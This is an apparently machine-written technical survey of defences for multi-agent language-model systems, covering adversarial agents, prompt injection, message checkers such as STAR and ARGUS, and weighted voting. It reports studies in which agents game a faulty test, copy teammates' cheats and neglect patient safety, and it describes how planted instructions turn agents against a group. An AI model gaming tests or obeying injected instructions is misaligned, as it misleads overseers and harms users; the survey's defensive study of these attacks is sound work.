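# Defending multi-agent AI systems with and without retraining: costs, generality and limits

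## Adversarial agents and what it means to defend without retraining

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. Each agent is a language model that acts in steps, reading messages or data and then writing a reply or calling a tool such as a search engine or an email account. Developers combine agents so that the agents can divide up a job or catch one another's mistakes. However, the messages they exchange also give an adversarial agent a way to mislead the rest. An adversarial agent works against the group's purpose because an attacker built it, controls it or has misled it. Some defences leave every model unchanged and surround the agents with checks, voting rules or software limits. Others train a separate detector or the agents themselves.

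In *SoK*, a review of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) define such a system as two or more participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared memory, collective decisions or delegated tasks. By this definition, five copies of one model that argue with each other are a multi-agent system, but a single agent that drafts, criticises and revises its own plan is not, however many model calls it makes.

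### How five agents reach an answer

The simplest case is a group that discusses a question and then votes. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, write the reply of agent $i$ in round $t$ as

$$r_i^{(t)} = \mathrm{LLM}\left(q,\ M_i^{(t-1)},\ O_i^{(t-1)}\right)$$

Here $q$ is the question, $M_i$ is the agent's memory of the discussion so far, and $O_i$ is the set of replies its neighbours gave in the previous round. The topology, or pattern of who can send messages to whom, determines each agent's neighbours. In a chain, each agent reads only the message of the one before it, while in a complete network every agent reads messages from all the others. An adversarial agent receives the same inputs as the others, but its policy is to write whatever best supports the attacker's answer.

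After the last round, $T$, the system counts the votes of all $N$ agents:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[f\left(r_i^{(T)}\right) = y\right]$$

The function $f$ extracts the chosen option from each agent's text, and the bracket equals 1 if that option is $y$ and 0 otherwise. This rule is called majority voting in the literature, though an option needs only the most votes to win, not more than half.

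Luo and colleagues tested a system of five agents, two of them adversarial, that hold three rounds of discussion and then vote. Suppose the right answer is A and the adversarial agents want D. If all three honest agents (those that simply do the task) vote for A, A wins three to two. If one of them switches to D, D wins three to two. If the honest agents split their votes among A, B and C, D wins with two votes even though the adversarial agents persuaded nobody.

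Luo and colleagues connected their agents in a tree. One possible tree links agent 1 to agents 2 and 3, and agent 2 also to agents 4 and 5. In this tree, an adversarial agent 2 speaks directly to three of the other four agents, while an adversarial agent 5 speaks only to agent 2. If the agents have nothing to read in the first round, agent 5's opening argument can reach agent 2 in the second round and agent 1 in the third, but the agents vote before it reaches agent 3.

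Measurements confirm that the way agents are connected affects how many behave unsafely under attack. *AdvEvo-MARL* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested groups of three undefended agents, built on a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, by inserting hostile prompts into their messages as they solved competition mathematics problems. In a chain, 15% of the agents behaved unsafely at some point, compared with 22.5% in a tree and 68% in a complete network.

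A minority of two adversarial agents can also seriously distort a vote. Luo and colleagues tested this on 400 commonsense questions, with no defence in place and no coordination between the two adversaries. The attacker's answer won 39.5% of the time when the agents ran on Qwen-Plus and 81.5% when they ran on GPT-5-Nano. Both models are well behind the best of late 2026, and because the same attack had such different results on each, a single figure for how easily agents give in would be misleading.

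### Where the attacker stands and what the attacker wants

Yang and colleagues distinguish four positions an attacker can hold. An external attacker controls something outside the group that an agent reads, such as a web page or the output of a tool. A user-level attacker works through the same interface as any legitimate user. A member attacker controls one or more of the agents, as in the example, where the attacker controls two. An infrastructure attacker controls a part that the agents share: the router that delivers messages, the memory store, the coordinator that counts the votes, or the defence itself.

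The attacker's position determines which defences can work. If an attacker controls the infrastructure that produces the count, the result can be false even if all five agents are honest, and a message checker that runs inside the captured coordinator is useless. The positions also overlap. A hostile web page that misleads agent 4 has in effect turned it into an adversarial member, and Luo and colleagues assume a similar route, in which the attacker takes over the two agents by planting text in their prompts.

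Yang and colleagues point out that an attacker's position doesn't determine what it can do. One member attacker may only be able to talk, while another can also rewrite shared memory or use a privileged tool. In their audit of 44 security evaluations, the member attacker is among the most common settings, but 42 evaluations fix the group's membership before the run starts. There is therefore little evidence about systems that agents join and leave during a run.

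Attackers also have different goals, and they can cause two kinds of harm that require different defences. The first is false content that persuades other agents. For example, the two adversarial agents argue for D, an honest agent comes to agree, and the vote goes wrong. The second is an injected instruction that causes an action. Prompt injection is text placed in a message, document or tool result so that a model treats it as an instruction. Suppose agent 4 can send email, and a page it reads in the second round contains an instruction to forward the user's files. If agent 4 complies, the vote after the third round comes too late to stop the email. A software rule that forbids the email would stop it, but the same rule would not stop an agent from making a bad argument for D.

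Each harm has a version that the obvious check misses. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which outside content enters the system, trusted agents pass it along as ordinary work, and an agent with permission to run code or send mail acts on it. Every handoff looks valid to the agent that receives it. For persuasion, they cite work in which individually true reports lead a group to a false conclusion, so even a perfect fact-checker would let every report through.

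Labels in the literature blur the distinction between persuasion and hostile instructions. The "prompt injection" test in *INFA-Guard* (2026) uses misleading material based on quiz questions, which is persuasion, and a separate "tool attack" test covers hostile instructions. Anyone comparing defences has to check what each test involves, not just what it is called.

### Three classes of defence

Defences can be grouped by which models, if any, they train, meaning whose weights (numerical parameters) they adjust on data. A training-free defence trains no new model and instead uses prompts, rules, thresholds and existing models. For example, STAR, a method by Luo and colleagues, has a language model check messages sentence by sentence. A trained detector is a separate model trained to find or remove hostile messages while the agents stay unchanged. G-Safeguard, for example, looks for suspicious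 agents in the graph of their messages. A training-based defence changes the weights of the agents themselves, as Pan and colleagues do when they train agents against attackers that improve alongside them.

Most of the literature uses two classes instead of three, and the two-way splits contradict each other. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey, classifies dedicated detection models as "training-based", together with retrained agents. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) contrasts training-based defences with "inference-time" ones that leave the model's parameters alone, so a trained filter counts as inference-time. Both choices are defensible, because a trained filter needs data and may fail on attacks unlike those data, as a retrained agent may, but it can also protect a model that nobody is allowed to modify, as a prompt can. It is better treated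 as a third class.

Every language model is trained, but a checker made by prompting one counts as "training-free" if nobody trained the model for that job. PromptArmor is training-free because it prompts a general-purpose model to find and remove injected text. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) fine-tunes a dedicated model for the same task, which makes that model a trained detector. Llama Guard, a ready-made model for flagging harmful text, is also a trained detector, even for a user who only downloads it, because its developers trained it for that task.

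A training-free defence can still depend on prior knowledge. In *When Collaboration Becomes a Trigger*, Xiao, Feng and Zhang (2026) audited what prior knowledge each defence in their comparison required. AutoDefense, for example, uses GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each agent's message is valid. The defender doesn't have to train anything, but Xiao and colleagues note that they have no control over the prior knowledge already in the proprietary model.

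A defence is harder to classify when its threshold was tuned on attack data. The threshold is a number in a rule, not a model parameter, so the defence can still be training-free, but that number can contain a lot of information about the attack. STAR flags an agent once the verifier's summed confidence in the agent's false statements exceeds 0.3, and Luo and colleagues do not explain the choice of 0.3. In Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the trained detector BlindGuard isolates a fixed number of agents, which the experimenters set to the true number of poisoned agents. A real defender would rarely know that number. By contrast, *SAIGuard* (2026) trains its detector only on harmless conversations and uses the same conversations to set its alarm thresholds. Classifying defences by what was fitted therefore leaves open which attacks the defender had seen when choosing the settings.

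The question of what counts as defending without retraining matters most when a program writes the prompts. *AegisLLM* (Cai, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) defends a model using four prompted roles. An orchestrator decides whether a request is safe, a responder answers it, an evaluator checks the answer, and a deflector issues refusals. An optimiser then tries variants of the prompts, scores them on labelled requests and keeps the best, without changing any model's weights. On a benchmark of hazardous knowledge, where the aim is to make the system behave as if it did not know the answers, Cai and colleagues report near-perfect results with 20 training examples and fewer than 300 model calls.

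AegisLLM is training-free by the definition, yet it uses labelled examples, a score, and a search for whatever raises the score, which is most of what people ordinarily mean by training. In access and computing requirements it seems to belong with the training-free defences, because a developer can optimise prompts for a closed model. Its generality seems as doubtful as a trained detector's, because prompts optimised against one set of attacks may do worse on another. Its published tests also cover hazardous questions and harmful requests put to the system, not a hostile member of a voting group, so they offer no direct evidence about the five-agent case.

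Other defences also improve themselves without retraining, as AegisLLM does. *AEGIS* (2025), a separate project despite the name, criticises most training-free defences for relying on handwritten prompts or templates, and automates the search for better ones. *Beyond Handcrafted Security* (2026) uses recorded failures to revise the safeguards around an agent. As more defences improve themselves this way, the label "training-free" will become a poorer guide to how much a defence has learned from past attacks.

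### What the defender needs access to

A defender who can read only the agents' messages has fewer options than one who runs the models. For example, one defense gives more influence to agents that are more confident in their answers. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025) uses this idea in a method for reaching agreement when some agents are faulty or hostile. The crudest way to measure confidence is to ask each agent how sure it is. *Persuasion from Within* (2026) points out that an adversarial agent can simply claim high confidence, and instead computes confidence from token probabilities, the likelihoods that the model assigned to the pieces of text in its answer. A third method trains a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers it produces while it works, but a defender usually has to run the model to read them.

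| Access | Example of what it allows | Class of that example |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | Ask each agent how confident it is | Training-free |
| Token probabilities | Compute confidence from the model's own output probabilities | Training-free |
| Weights, to run the model and read its hidden states | Train a classifier on the hidden states | Trained detector |
| Weights, to change them | Retrain the agents to resist attack | Training-based |

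Whether a defence requires training does not determine what access it needs to the model. *PVDetector* (2026) lists Attention Tracker among the training-free detectors, but that tool uses the model's attention, which is how the model internally weights one part of the input against another, and a text-only interface does not show this. *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026) also reads internal activations at every step, and Xiao and colleagues restrict their hidden-state detector to models that the defender hosts. *SAIGuard*, by contrast, requires training but protects agents that run on GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, and its experiments needed a single graphics card.

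A company that runs all five agents on open-weight models can use every class of defense. If the agents run on a closed model behind a vendor's interface, the company can still check messages, change the voting rule, restrict tools and add a detector that reads text. It cannot inspect hidden states, and it can retrain only if the vendor offers that as a service. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* says fine-tuning is often impractical for proprietary models because it requires access to the weights and a lot of computing power.

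*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) distinguishes closed systems under unified control from open ones in which agents from different developers work together. Suppose two of the five agents in a company's system belong to other firms. The company can retrain its own three to be harder to mislead, but it cannot retrain the other two, which it has most reason to distrust. It also cannot rely on numbers the outside agents supply, such as token probabilities, because the sender can make them up. The dependable tools are those that work on what the outside agents write and on what the company's own software lets them do.

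### How to tell whether a defence works

Task success rate is the share of test cases in which the system completes its proper task correctly. *When Agents Go Rogue* reports a "task completion rate", which differs because it counts any run with a final output, right or wrong. A system that answers D every time would score 100% on it.

Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attacker gets the result that the test defines as success; lower is better. Luo and colleagues count an attack as successful only when the final answer is the particular wrong answer the attacker chose, so the task success rate and the attack success rate need not add up to 100%. On general-knowledge questions, undefended Qwen-Plus agents had a task success rate of 73.75% and an attack success rate of 21.5%. In the remaining 4.75% of runs, the final answer was neither correct nor the one the attacker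 chose.

Other studies define attack success rate differently. *INFA-Guard* measures the share of agents that behave maliciously or wrongly, rather than the share of runs that end badly. In the earlier example, where A wins the vote by three to two, the attack success rate is 0% per run but 40% per agent if the count includes the two adversarial agents. Yang and colleagues found 13 evaluations that compute their own attack success rates, with differing units and conditions for success, and warn against ranking these figures side by side.

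Ties also make it harder to define a successful attack. In one of Xiao and colleagues' experiments, on 20 school mathematics problems, four poisoned agents won the vote outright 15% of the time and tied it 70% of the time. The attack mostly failed if the goal was a specific wrong answer, but it succeeded in 85% of the runs if the goal was only to prevent a right one.

Contagion rate is the share of agents that behave unsafely at any point in a run, even if the final output is safe. Pan and colleagues gave one of three GPT-3.5 agents in a complete network a malicious character. No run ended in a harmful output, but the contagion rate was 21.5%. With only three agents, the planted agent could account for that entire rate, so the result does not prove that unsafe behavior spread. The measure still matters when agents have tools, because an unsafe step in the second round may cause harm before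 the run ends.

The false positive rate is the share of harmless messages or requests that a defence blocks or refuses. This rate also depends on the unit counted. Xiao and colleagues measure the share of harmless agents that the defence flags at least once, which grows with the length of the conversation. Suppose a checker has an independent 5% chance of wrongly flagging each honest message. Over three rounds, a given honest agent has about a 14% chance of being flagged at least once. The three honest agents send nine messages in total, so the chance that at least one of them is flagged is about 37%. If the system then bars one flagged honest agent from voting and misses both attackers, a three-to-two win for A becomes a two-two tie, a result the attackers had failed to get by persuasion.

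All of these rates depend on what the attacker knew. An adaptive attacker knows the defence and adjusts the attack to it. A rule that trusts confident agents may do well in a test where the adversarial agents don't adapt to it. But if the rule relies on stated confidence, it fails as soon as an attacker knows about it, because adversarial agents can simply claim to be certain.

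## Asking models to check messages between agents

A language model can often recognise a false or hostile message when prompted to check for one. Several training-free defences rely on this. The simplest adds a few lines of warning to each agent's instructions, and the most detailed has a separate model check every reply sentence by sentence.

### Warnings and example memories

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, tested two ways of warning agents. One was a general safety instruction in the system prompt, the standing text that tells an agent its role. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory, placed at the start of the agent's history, of receiving a malicious request and handling it safely. Each had a passive version, which only encouraged caution or refusal, and an active version, which also encouraged the agent to stop the request from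 spreading. The false memories involved situations unrelated to the attack being tested, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to some address.

Seven agents, including a manager and an engineer in charge of a robot, ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. Once the agents had processed two messages, the experimenters sent one of the other five a malicious instruction meant to make the robot cause an explosion. Agents that fell for it mostly passed it on in their own words, so a filter looking for exact copies would have missed much of the spread. Peigné and colleagues ran 36 simulations for each combination of five OpenAI models and five conditions (the four defences and no defence).

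A second experiment measured what the warnings did to ordinary work. The experimenters took 30 agents from the middle of normal simulations, gave each one six odd but harmless requests, and counted how often it complied. The averages over the five models were:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Passive instruction | 87.2% | 52.3% |
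| Active instruction | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The "tax" in the title is the loss of cooperation that the instructions caused, shown in the last column. With the active instruction, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions in 36 runs, but it accepted only 16.7% of the harmless requests, down from 91.7%. An agent that refused everything would also have a perfect security score. The vaccines didn't reduce cooperation on average, perhaps because an example shows the agent what a hostile request looks like, while a general warning makes it suspicious of anything unusual.

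The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o-mini avoided the explosion in 50% of runs with or without the passive vaccine, and the active instruction lowered GPT-3.5's safety score from 86.1% to 66.7%. With 36 runs per condition, most of these figures have a standard error of 4 to 8 points, so small gaps mean little. Peigné and colleagues also note that they tested one laboratory, one kind of harm and fairly simple attacks, and that willingness to follow odd requests is only a rough measure of cooperation. The exact numbers probably don't apply to the models of late 2026, but the reason for measuring both columns still does.

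### Agents that question one another

A warning leaves the agent to decide when to be suspicious. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) presents two methods that give agents a more specific task. The first, Challenger, adds text to every agent's role description that lets it dispute the messages it receives. The second, Inspector, is an extra agent that intercepts all messages and corrects any errors it finds before delivery.

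Both methods depend on agents having abilities beyond those their roles require. In most multi-agent systems, the programmer, the tester and the analyst are the same model with different prompts, so the tester can usually detect errors in code even if its role is only to run it. Huang and colleagues argue that agents often let errors through because nobody has instructed them to object.

They tested this on 164 programming problems, using a chain of three agents (an analyst, a coder and a tester) in which the coder was faulty. In one version of the test, a language model had rewritten the coder's role description so that it would make errors that are hard to notice. In the other, a program inserted errors directly into the coder's messages. The figures are the share of problems solved:

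| Condition | No defence | Challenger | Inspector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faulty agent | 76.2% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 76.8% |
| Rewritten role | 43.3% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 75.0% |
| Inserted errors | 40.9% | 72.0% | 67.7% | 73.8% |

The rewritten role lowered the system's score by 32.9 points, and the two methods together restored 31.7 of them, the 96.4% recovery that Huang and colleagues report. When there was nothing to find, Challenger alone lowered the score by only 1.6 points, and the other two settings raised it slightly.

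Bugs in code are easier for a checker to catch, though, because a line is usually either right or wrong, and the faulty coder defends its mistakes less persistently than an agent trying to win a vote. When Luo and colleagues used the same two methods in their five-agent voting system, task success with GPT-5-Nano on commonsense questions rose only from 16.5% to 23.25%.

### Choosing which messages to check

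Inspector reads every message, which takes more computation as the group grows. *Goal-Aware Identification and Rectification of Misinformation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Mi and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARGUS, which monitors only a fixed number of channels, or links over which one agent sends messages to another. It changes which channels it monitors between rounds.

Before the first round there are no messages to judge, so ARGUS goes by the topology. It scores each channel $e$ by how many of the shortest routes between agents run through it:

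$$\mathrm{Score}(e) = \frac{1}{N_{\mathrm{norm}}} \sum_{i \neq j} \frac{\sigma_{ij}(e)}{\sigma_{ij}}$$

Here $\sigma_{ij}$ is the number of shortest routes from agent $i$ to agent $j$, $\sigma_{ij}(e)$ is the number of those that use channel $e$, and $N_{\mathrm{norm}}$ only rescales the result. In the earlier five-agent tree (1 linked to 2 and 3, and 2 also to 4 and 5), the link between agents 1 and 2 is on the shortest route for six of the ten pairs of agents, and each of the other links is on the route for four. ARGUS would therefore watch the link between 1 and 2 first. It also tries to cover many different senders, so that its monitoring isn't concentrated in one busy part of the network.

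A corrective agent then reads the messages on the chosen channels sentence by sentence, compares their claims with the model's existing knowledge, and rewrites false ones in a form meant to persuade the recipient. If the errors seem to push in one direction, it also writes down its guess at what the attacker wants the group to believe. This guess is the "goal" in the method's name. After the round, ARGUS measures how close in meaning each sentence the agents exchanged is to the guessed goal. It then chooses which channels the corrective agent checks next, using a weighted sum of this similarity, the channel's position and its number of messages.

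Li and colleagues tested ARGUS on 108 realistic tasks, each with four to eight plausible but false arguments planted in an agent's prompt, in a tool or in a shared database. GPT-4o scored how far the final output served the attacker's goal, from 0 to 10. Averaged over four models and the three ways of planting the arguments, ARGUS lowered this score from 4.7 to 3.4 and raised task success from 71% to 78%. Without an attack, the figures were 1.28 and 87%, so ARGUS undid less than half of the attack's effect on either measure.

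Changing the channels ARGUS checks from round to round mattered more than using step-by-step reasoning to correct messages. With the false arguments in an agent's prompt, the score was 4.88 with no defence and 3.50 with ARGUS (lower is better). It rose to 4.55 when Li and colleagues kept ARGUS on the same channels in every round, and to 3.90 when they removed the step-by-step reasoning from the correction.

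### STAR, step by step

STAR, Luo and colleagues' method, checks every agent's reply in every round, so it does not need to choose channels. Besides correcting text, it scores each agent and takes the vote away from agents with high scores.

First, STAR splits the reply of agent $i$ into sentences $u_{i,1}, \dots, u_{i,L}$ and gives them all to a verifier, a language model that also sees the question. In a single call, the verifier returns three things for each sentence:

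$$(z_{i,m},\ \rho_{i,m},\ e_{i,m}) = V(u_{i,m})$$

The label $z$ is 1 if the verifier judges the sentence correct and 0 if false. The number $\rho$, between 0 and 1, is the verifier's confidence in that label. For a false sentence, $e$ contains the misleading claim and a correct statement to replace it.

STAR then adds up the confidence scores of the false sentences to get the agent's suspicion score for round $t$:

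$$\Omega_i^{(t)} = \sum_{m=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\left[z_{i,m} = 0\right] \rho_{i,m}$$

An agent is suspicious if its score exceeds the threshold $\tau = 0.3$. STAR writes the corrections into the suspicious agent's reply before its neighbours read it:

$$\hat{r}_i^{(t)} = R\left(r_i^{(t)},\ \{e_{i,m} : z_{i,m} = 0\}\right) \quad \text{if } \Omega_i^{(t)} > \tau$$

The rest of the reply stays, including anything true and useful in it. Finally, the system counts the votes as usual but leaves out the set $S$ of suspicious agents:

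$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i \notin S} \mathbb{1}\left[f\left(r_i^{(T)}\right) = y\right]$$

Luo and colleagues publish one case in full. The question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at the stadium, and the right answer is "concert". The adversarial agent argues for "building". In its first sentence, it states that the building needs power for the lighting, sound and stage effects. In its second, it adds that a modern concert could not take place without this. The verifier labels both sentences correct, with confidence 0.95 and 0.90. In its third, the agent concludes that the building's reliance on electricity is the most fundamental condition for the event. The verifier labels this false, but with a confidence of only 0.40.

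The first two sentences contribute nothing to the sum, because the verifier accepted them:

$$\Omega = 0 + 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 > 0.3$$

STAR therefore flags the agent, replaces the conclusion with a statement that the band needed power for its instruments and equipment, and drops the agent's vote. The score exceeded the threshold only narrowly. At a confidence of 0.30 it would not have, and STAR would have kept both the false conclusion and the vote. Luo and colleagues attribute the low confidence to a known tendency of language models to be less confident when identifying falsehoods than when confirming truths.

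Because the score is a sum, it also grows with the number of sentences. An honest agent that writes a long answer and gets two doubtful "false" labels, each with confidence 0.2, ends up with the same 0.40 as the attacker. The score also does not distinguish an agent that lies from one that is mistaken. This matters for the vote but hardly for the correction, since a false sentence needs correcting either way. Luo and colleagues limited STAR to flagging at most three agents per round. They do not specify whether an agent flagged only in an early round loses its vote at the end.

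To find out which part of the defense makes it effective, they removed the correction and the vote rule in turn. The table gives the average task success rate across three models and three sets of questions. In the last column, the two adversarial agents read each other's messages and either support the other's argument or offer a new one.

| Version | Attackers act separately | Attackers cooperate |
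|---|---|---|
| No defence | 35.7% | 30.3% |
| Only the vote rule | 47.4% | 42.5% |
| Only the correction | 64.8% | 62.7% |
| Full STAR | 70.0% | 69.6% |

Correction alone achieves most of the gain, probably because the attackers have already persuaded some of the honest agents by the last round, and removing two votes doesn't undo that. The vote rule still helps, slightly more so when the attackers cooperate.

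Luo and colleagues also report that STAR's detection accuracy, the share of malicious agents it identified, exceeded 70% with every model and set of questions. If the two attackers in a group were equally likely to escape and their chances were independent, a 70% rate would catch both in only about half of the discussions. The measure also doesn't count honest agents who lost their vote by mistake. STAR roughly doubles the number of tokens (pieces of text) that the models process.

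### What a checker misses

A checker that relies only on its own knowledge cannot correct false claims about things it does not know. Li and colleagues define misinformation as content that contradicts knowledge already in the model, and they acknowledge that recent or changing outside information would need other defences. If an agent reports this morning's share price or quotes a line from a customer's file, the checker has nothing to compare the claim with, so it can only guess or let the claim pass. Luo and colleagues want to add external sources to STAR for this reason, but a checker that searches the web may read pages written by an attacker.

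In one experiment, Li and colleagues gave ARGUS's corrective agent the truth about each false claim. When the false arguments were in an agent's prompt, this lowered the score for serving the attacker's goal only slightly, from 3.50 to 3.32. The planted claims were about things the models already knew, so the experiment could not measure the value of knowledge they lacked. It does suggest that a well-informed corrector is not enough, because the score stayed far above the 1.28 that the system had without an attack. Either false claims travelled over channels ARGUS wasn't monitoring, or the other agents did not accept the corrections.

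The checker also reads the same hostile text as the agents, and that text can mislead it. In a code review example from Huang and colleagues, an agent noticed a bug but approved the program when it came back with the bug unchanged and a comment saying it had been fixed. All six systems in their study were vulnerable to this. STAR's verifier has a related weakness, because it reads one agent's reply at a time. Its prompt tells it not to mark a sentence as false merely because the sentence refers to replies it cannot see. This rule keeps the verifier from flagging honest agents that discuss their neighbours' arguments, but it also makes it harder for STAR to catch an agent that misreports what the others said.

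Fact-checking also does little against an injected instruction. "Forward the user's files to this address" is neither true nor false, so a verifier that sorts sentences into correct and incorrect can't label it properly. Peigné and colleagues' warnings and vaccines do address hostile instructions, since agents learn to refuse a kind of request. ARGUS and STAR mainly address persuasion. Li and colleagues' "tool injection" test, despite its name, plants false arguments in a tool and measures whether the agents come to believe them.

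### One guard or several

Researchers who prefer to train the agents themselves object to using a separate guard. Pan and colleagues call it a single point of failure, because nothing protects the other agents once an attacker has compromised it, and they add that using more guards quickly raises the cost. *Evo-MARL* (2025) makes the same objection and argues that even a working guard gives limited protection if the agents behind it cannot recognize what is unsafe. Both groups propose training as the alternative, so they have a reason to stress the weakness, but it is real. In STAR, one verifier decides what every agent reads and who may vote. An attacker who controlled it could rewrite honest replies and disqualify honest agents, which is more power than two adversarial members have.

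The natural response is to spread the checks across agents. In Challenger, every agent already examines what it receives, so no single failure disables the defence. Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, provide some evidence on how well a second line of checks works. They gave harmful tasks to systems in which a planner divides work among sub-agents, and recorded which part of the system refused. The attack came mostly through the request itself, with no compromised agent, so the results are more relevant to layered checks in general than to defence against such an agent.

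In Magentic, one of these systems, a planner running on GPT-4o stopped only 3.5% of a set of openly harmful requests, but the sub-agents stopped another 52%. With a smaller model, Qwen3 30B, the planner stopped none and the sub-agents stopped 82%. However, with the same small model, 99% of a set of risky coding tasks went through without any agent objecting.

The coding result suggests a limit to how much extra checkers can help. If one checker misses 20% of attacks and three checkers err independently, all three will miss only 0.8% of attacks. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three may miss the same 20%. Using different models as checkers should reduce this overlap, though it also gives the attacker more models to search for weaknesses.

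Arora and colleagues describe two other ways distributed checks fail. First, agents may see too little of the task. Magentic's planner gives its web-browsing agent single steps, such as opening a site or clicking a button, that are each harmless alone. In a test with harmful web tasks, 66% ran without any agent refusing. Second, a refusal may have no effect. In about 5% of Magentic's risky coding runs with GPT-4o, a sub-agent refused or gave a warning and the system carried on anyway, for example by giving the job to another agent. A system that distributes its checks therefore also needs to give each checker enough context and make refusals binding.

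### Responsibility and bad examples in agent teams

Two studies from November 2026 examine how checks work inside teams of more recent models. Both are relevant to what a check needs in order to change a team's behaviour, although neither mainly tests against outside attackers.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight programmers, all cooperative and running on the same Claude model. In one task, they built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked them to catch at least 95% of cases and keep costs below a limit, but no program could do both. Teams tended to put the cost limit ahead of the patients. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's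 program than for the single agent's. With Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point.

Srinivasan and colleagues tried several kinds of review: a reviewer for each programmer, programmers reviewing one another, and the manager reviewing everyone. None reliably closed the gap, even when the prompt told reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. Two other measures did better. In one, the manager named a programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file. In the other, the manager wrote a safety specification for everyone before dividing up the work. On average across five models, the safety lead raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 percentage points, the specification by 15, and the two together by 32.

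The experimenters attribute this to diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams ran the finished program on real data less often than single agents did, and when they saw that it missed patients, they more often treated the problem as someone else's. Differences in testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it accounted for 84% of the gap between teams and single agents, although the experimenters observed these behaviours rather than assigning them. In a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, combining the lead and the specification was again the most reliable measure, but the lead alone added only 1.5 points and the explanation fitted less well.

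These results complicate the advice to spread checks over many agents. When cooperative agents all share responsibility for a check, it may not get done, and one agent with clear authority does better. But a safety lead who can change any file is also the agent an attacker would most like to control. The study doesn't settle how to balance reliable checking against this risk, because none of its teams contained an adversary.

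Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied what happens after a check catches cheating. Agents received programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The rules forbade cheating by writing code just to satisfy that test, and required agents to report a task they could not complete. Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The cheats stayed in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of the 172 agents that then read them (34%) cheated too. In a separate experiment with the same model, agents working alone cheated 7% of the time.

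Vaid concludes that rejection gives only a little protection. In another experiment, 96% of agents copied a cheat that was marked as accepted in the record, and 68% still copied it when a further line said that an audit had reversed the decision. One probable reason is that the cheat, whatever its label, gave agents working code that passed the faulty test, which every honest solution failed. This suggests that a message checker would protect agents better by removing or rewriting a bad message before others read it, as Inspector and STAR do, than by attaching a warning, though Vaid did not test removal.

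Warnings from honest teammates worked better than the reviewer's label if they came early. After a teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record contained no verdict, compared with 82% when it already marked the cheat as accepted. Results also depended on the model, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so the rates may be quite different for other kinds of work.

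## Weighing and combining the agents' answers

A group of agents can reduce the damage from false messages by limiting each agent's influence on the result, even if it can't tell which messages are false. STAR does this in part when it drops suspects from the vote, and other defences rely mainly on this method. Some set an agent's influence by its past accuracy, some by its role in the current discussion, and some by the model's confidence in the words it produced.

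### What the attackers' votes are worth

In the five-agent vote, suppose the discussion makes each of the three honest agents switch from the right answer, A, to the attackers' answer, D, with probability 0.2, independently of the others. If all five agents vote, one switch is enough for D to win. The group therefore fails unless all three honest agents hold firm:

$$P(\text{failure}) = 1 - 0.8^3 = 0.488$$

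If the system excludes both adversarial agents, D needs at least two of the three remaining votes:

$$P(\text{failure}) = 3 \times 0.2^2 \times 0.8 + 0.2^3 = 0.104$$

Excluding the attackers' votes cuts the failure rate from 48.8% to 10.4%, even though the attackers persuade honest agents just as often. If the system isn't certain enough to exclude these votes, it can give them less weight instead. When each counts for less than half an honest vote, the two together count for less than one honest vote, so D still needs two honest agents to switch to it to win.

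Reducing an agent's weight also does less harm than barring it when the system suspects the wrong agent. If the system bars one honest agent and misses both attackers, A's win becomes a tie, but if it counts that agent's vote at 0.4 instead, A still wins by 2.4 to 2.

### How one agent can move the rest

The switching probability of 0.2 was only an assumption. In a real discussion, it depends on how much weight the agents give to one another's messages. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists developed to explain how opinions change in human groups. Let $b_i(t)$ be the probability that agent $i$ gives to answer D in round $t$. The agent's next opinion is a mixture of its initial opinion, its current one and those of its neighbours:

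$$b_i(t+1) = s_i\, b_i(0) + (1-s_i)\Big[\alpha_i\, b_i(t) + (1-\alpha_i)\sum_j w_{ij}\, b_j(t)\Big]$$

The stubbornness $s_i$ measures how strongly agent $i$ keeps to its initial opinion, and $\alpha_i$ measures how strongly it resists changing its current one. The weights $w_{ij}$, which add up to 1, measure how much each neighbour influences it.

The model has a simple solution for one attacker who never moves. The attacker's opinion is always 1. The honest agents all start at 0, have the same stubbornness $s$, give weight $w$ to the attacker and divide the remaining $1-w$ among themselves. To keep the algebra short, let $\alpha = 0$. Once opinions stop changing, every honest agent holds the same opinion $b$, so

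$$b = (1-s)\big[w + (1-w)\,b\big]$$

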